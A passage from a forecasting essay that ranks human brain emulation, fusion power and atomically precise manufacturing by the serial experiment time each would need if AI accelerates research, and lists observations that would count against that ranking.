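| Human emulation | Learns and remembers like a particular person | Measurements of how neurons change | 6–12 months | 2–20 |
| Fusion power | A station that sells electricity regularly | Full-scale machines and tested materials | 5 years (guess) | 6–25 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | A device that builds a copy of itself | Working intermediate machines | 5 years (guess) | 5–40, or never |

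The serial times for the two brain projects come from published estimates of chemistry and imaging. The others are guesses about how many rounds of building and testing engineers will need. The ranges in the last column overlap so much that the only fairly confident prediction is that a mouse connectome comes before a human emulation, which needs the same kind of map and much more.

The guesses differ from a ranking based on present maturity. Emulation ranks above fusion because its known physical steps take months instead of years, even though fusion scientists have working reactors and emulation researchers don't yet have a working emulation of a worm. This ranking depends entirely on AI solving the scientific problem quickly. If humans still do most of the research until the 2040s, fusion companies have plenty of time to finish first.

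### What would count against the ranking

The best early test is to compare how much AI speeds up different fields. If drug development or materials testing speeds up as much as mathematics, even though trials take as long as before, slow experiments are less of a bottleneck than the claim implies. If mathematics and software speed up a great deal but AI research stalls whenever a company's supply of chips stops growing, the estimates of what AI labour can achieve are too high.

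Brain emulation offers a sharper test. If AI runs many laboratories for five years and brain maps become cheap, but there is still no worm emulation that learns, then the table puts brain emulation in the wrong place. The missing input would be an understanding that neither parallel experiments nor abundant AI reasoning had supplied. It would also count against the ranking if a fusion power station opened before anyone had finished a mouse connectome, provided the mouse project had enough money for its microscopes.

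Atomically precise manufacturing could instead take less serial time than expected. An AI might design molecules that assemble themselves into a working arm on the first attempt, skipping the intermediate generations. The serial time in the table would then have reflected how people expected to do the work, and forecasters would have reason to doubt the other serial times that are also guesses.
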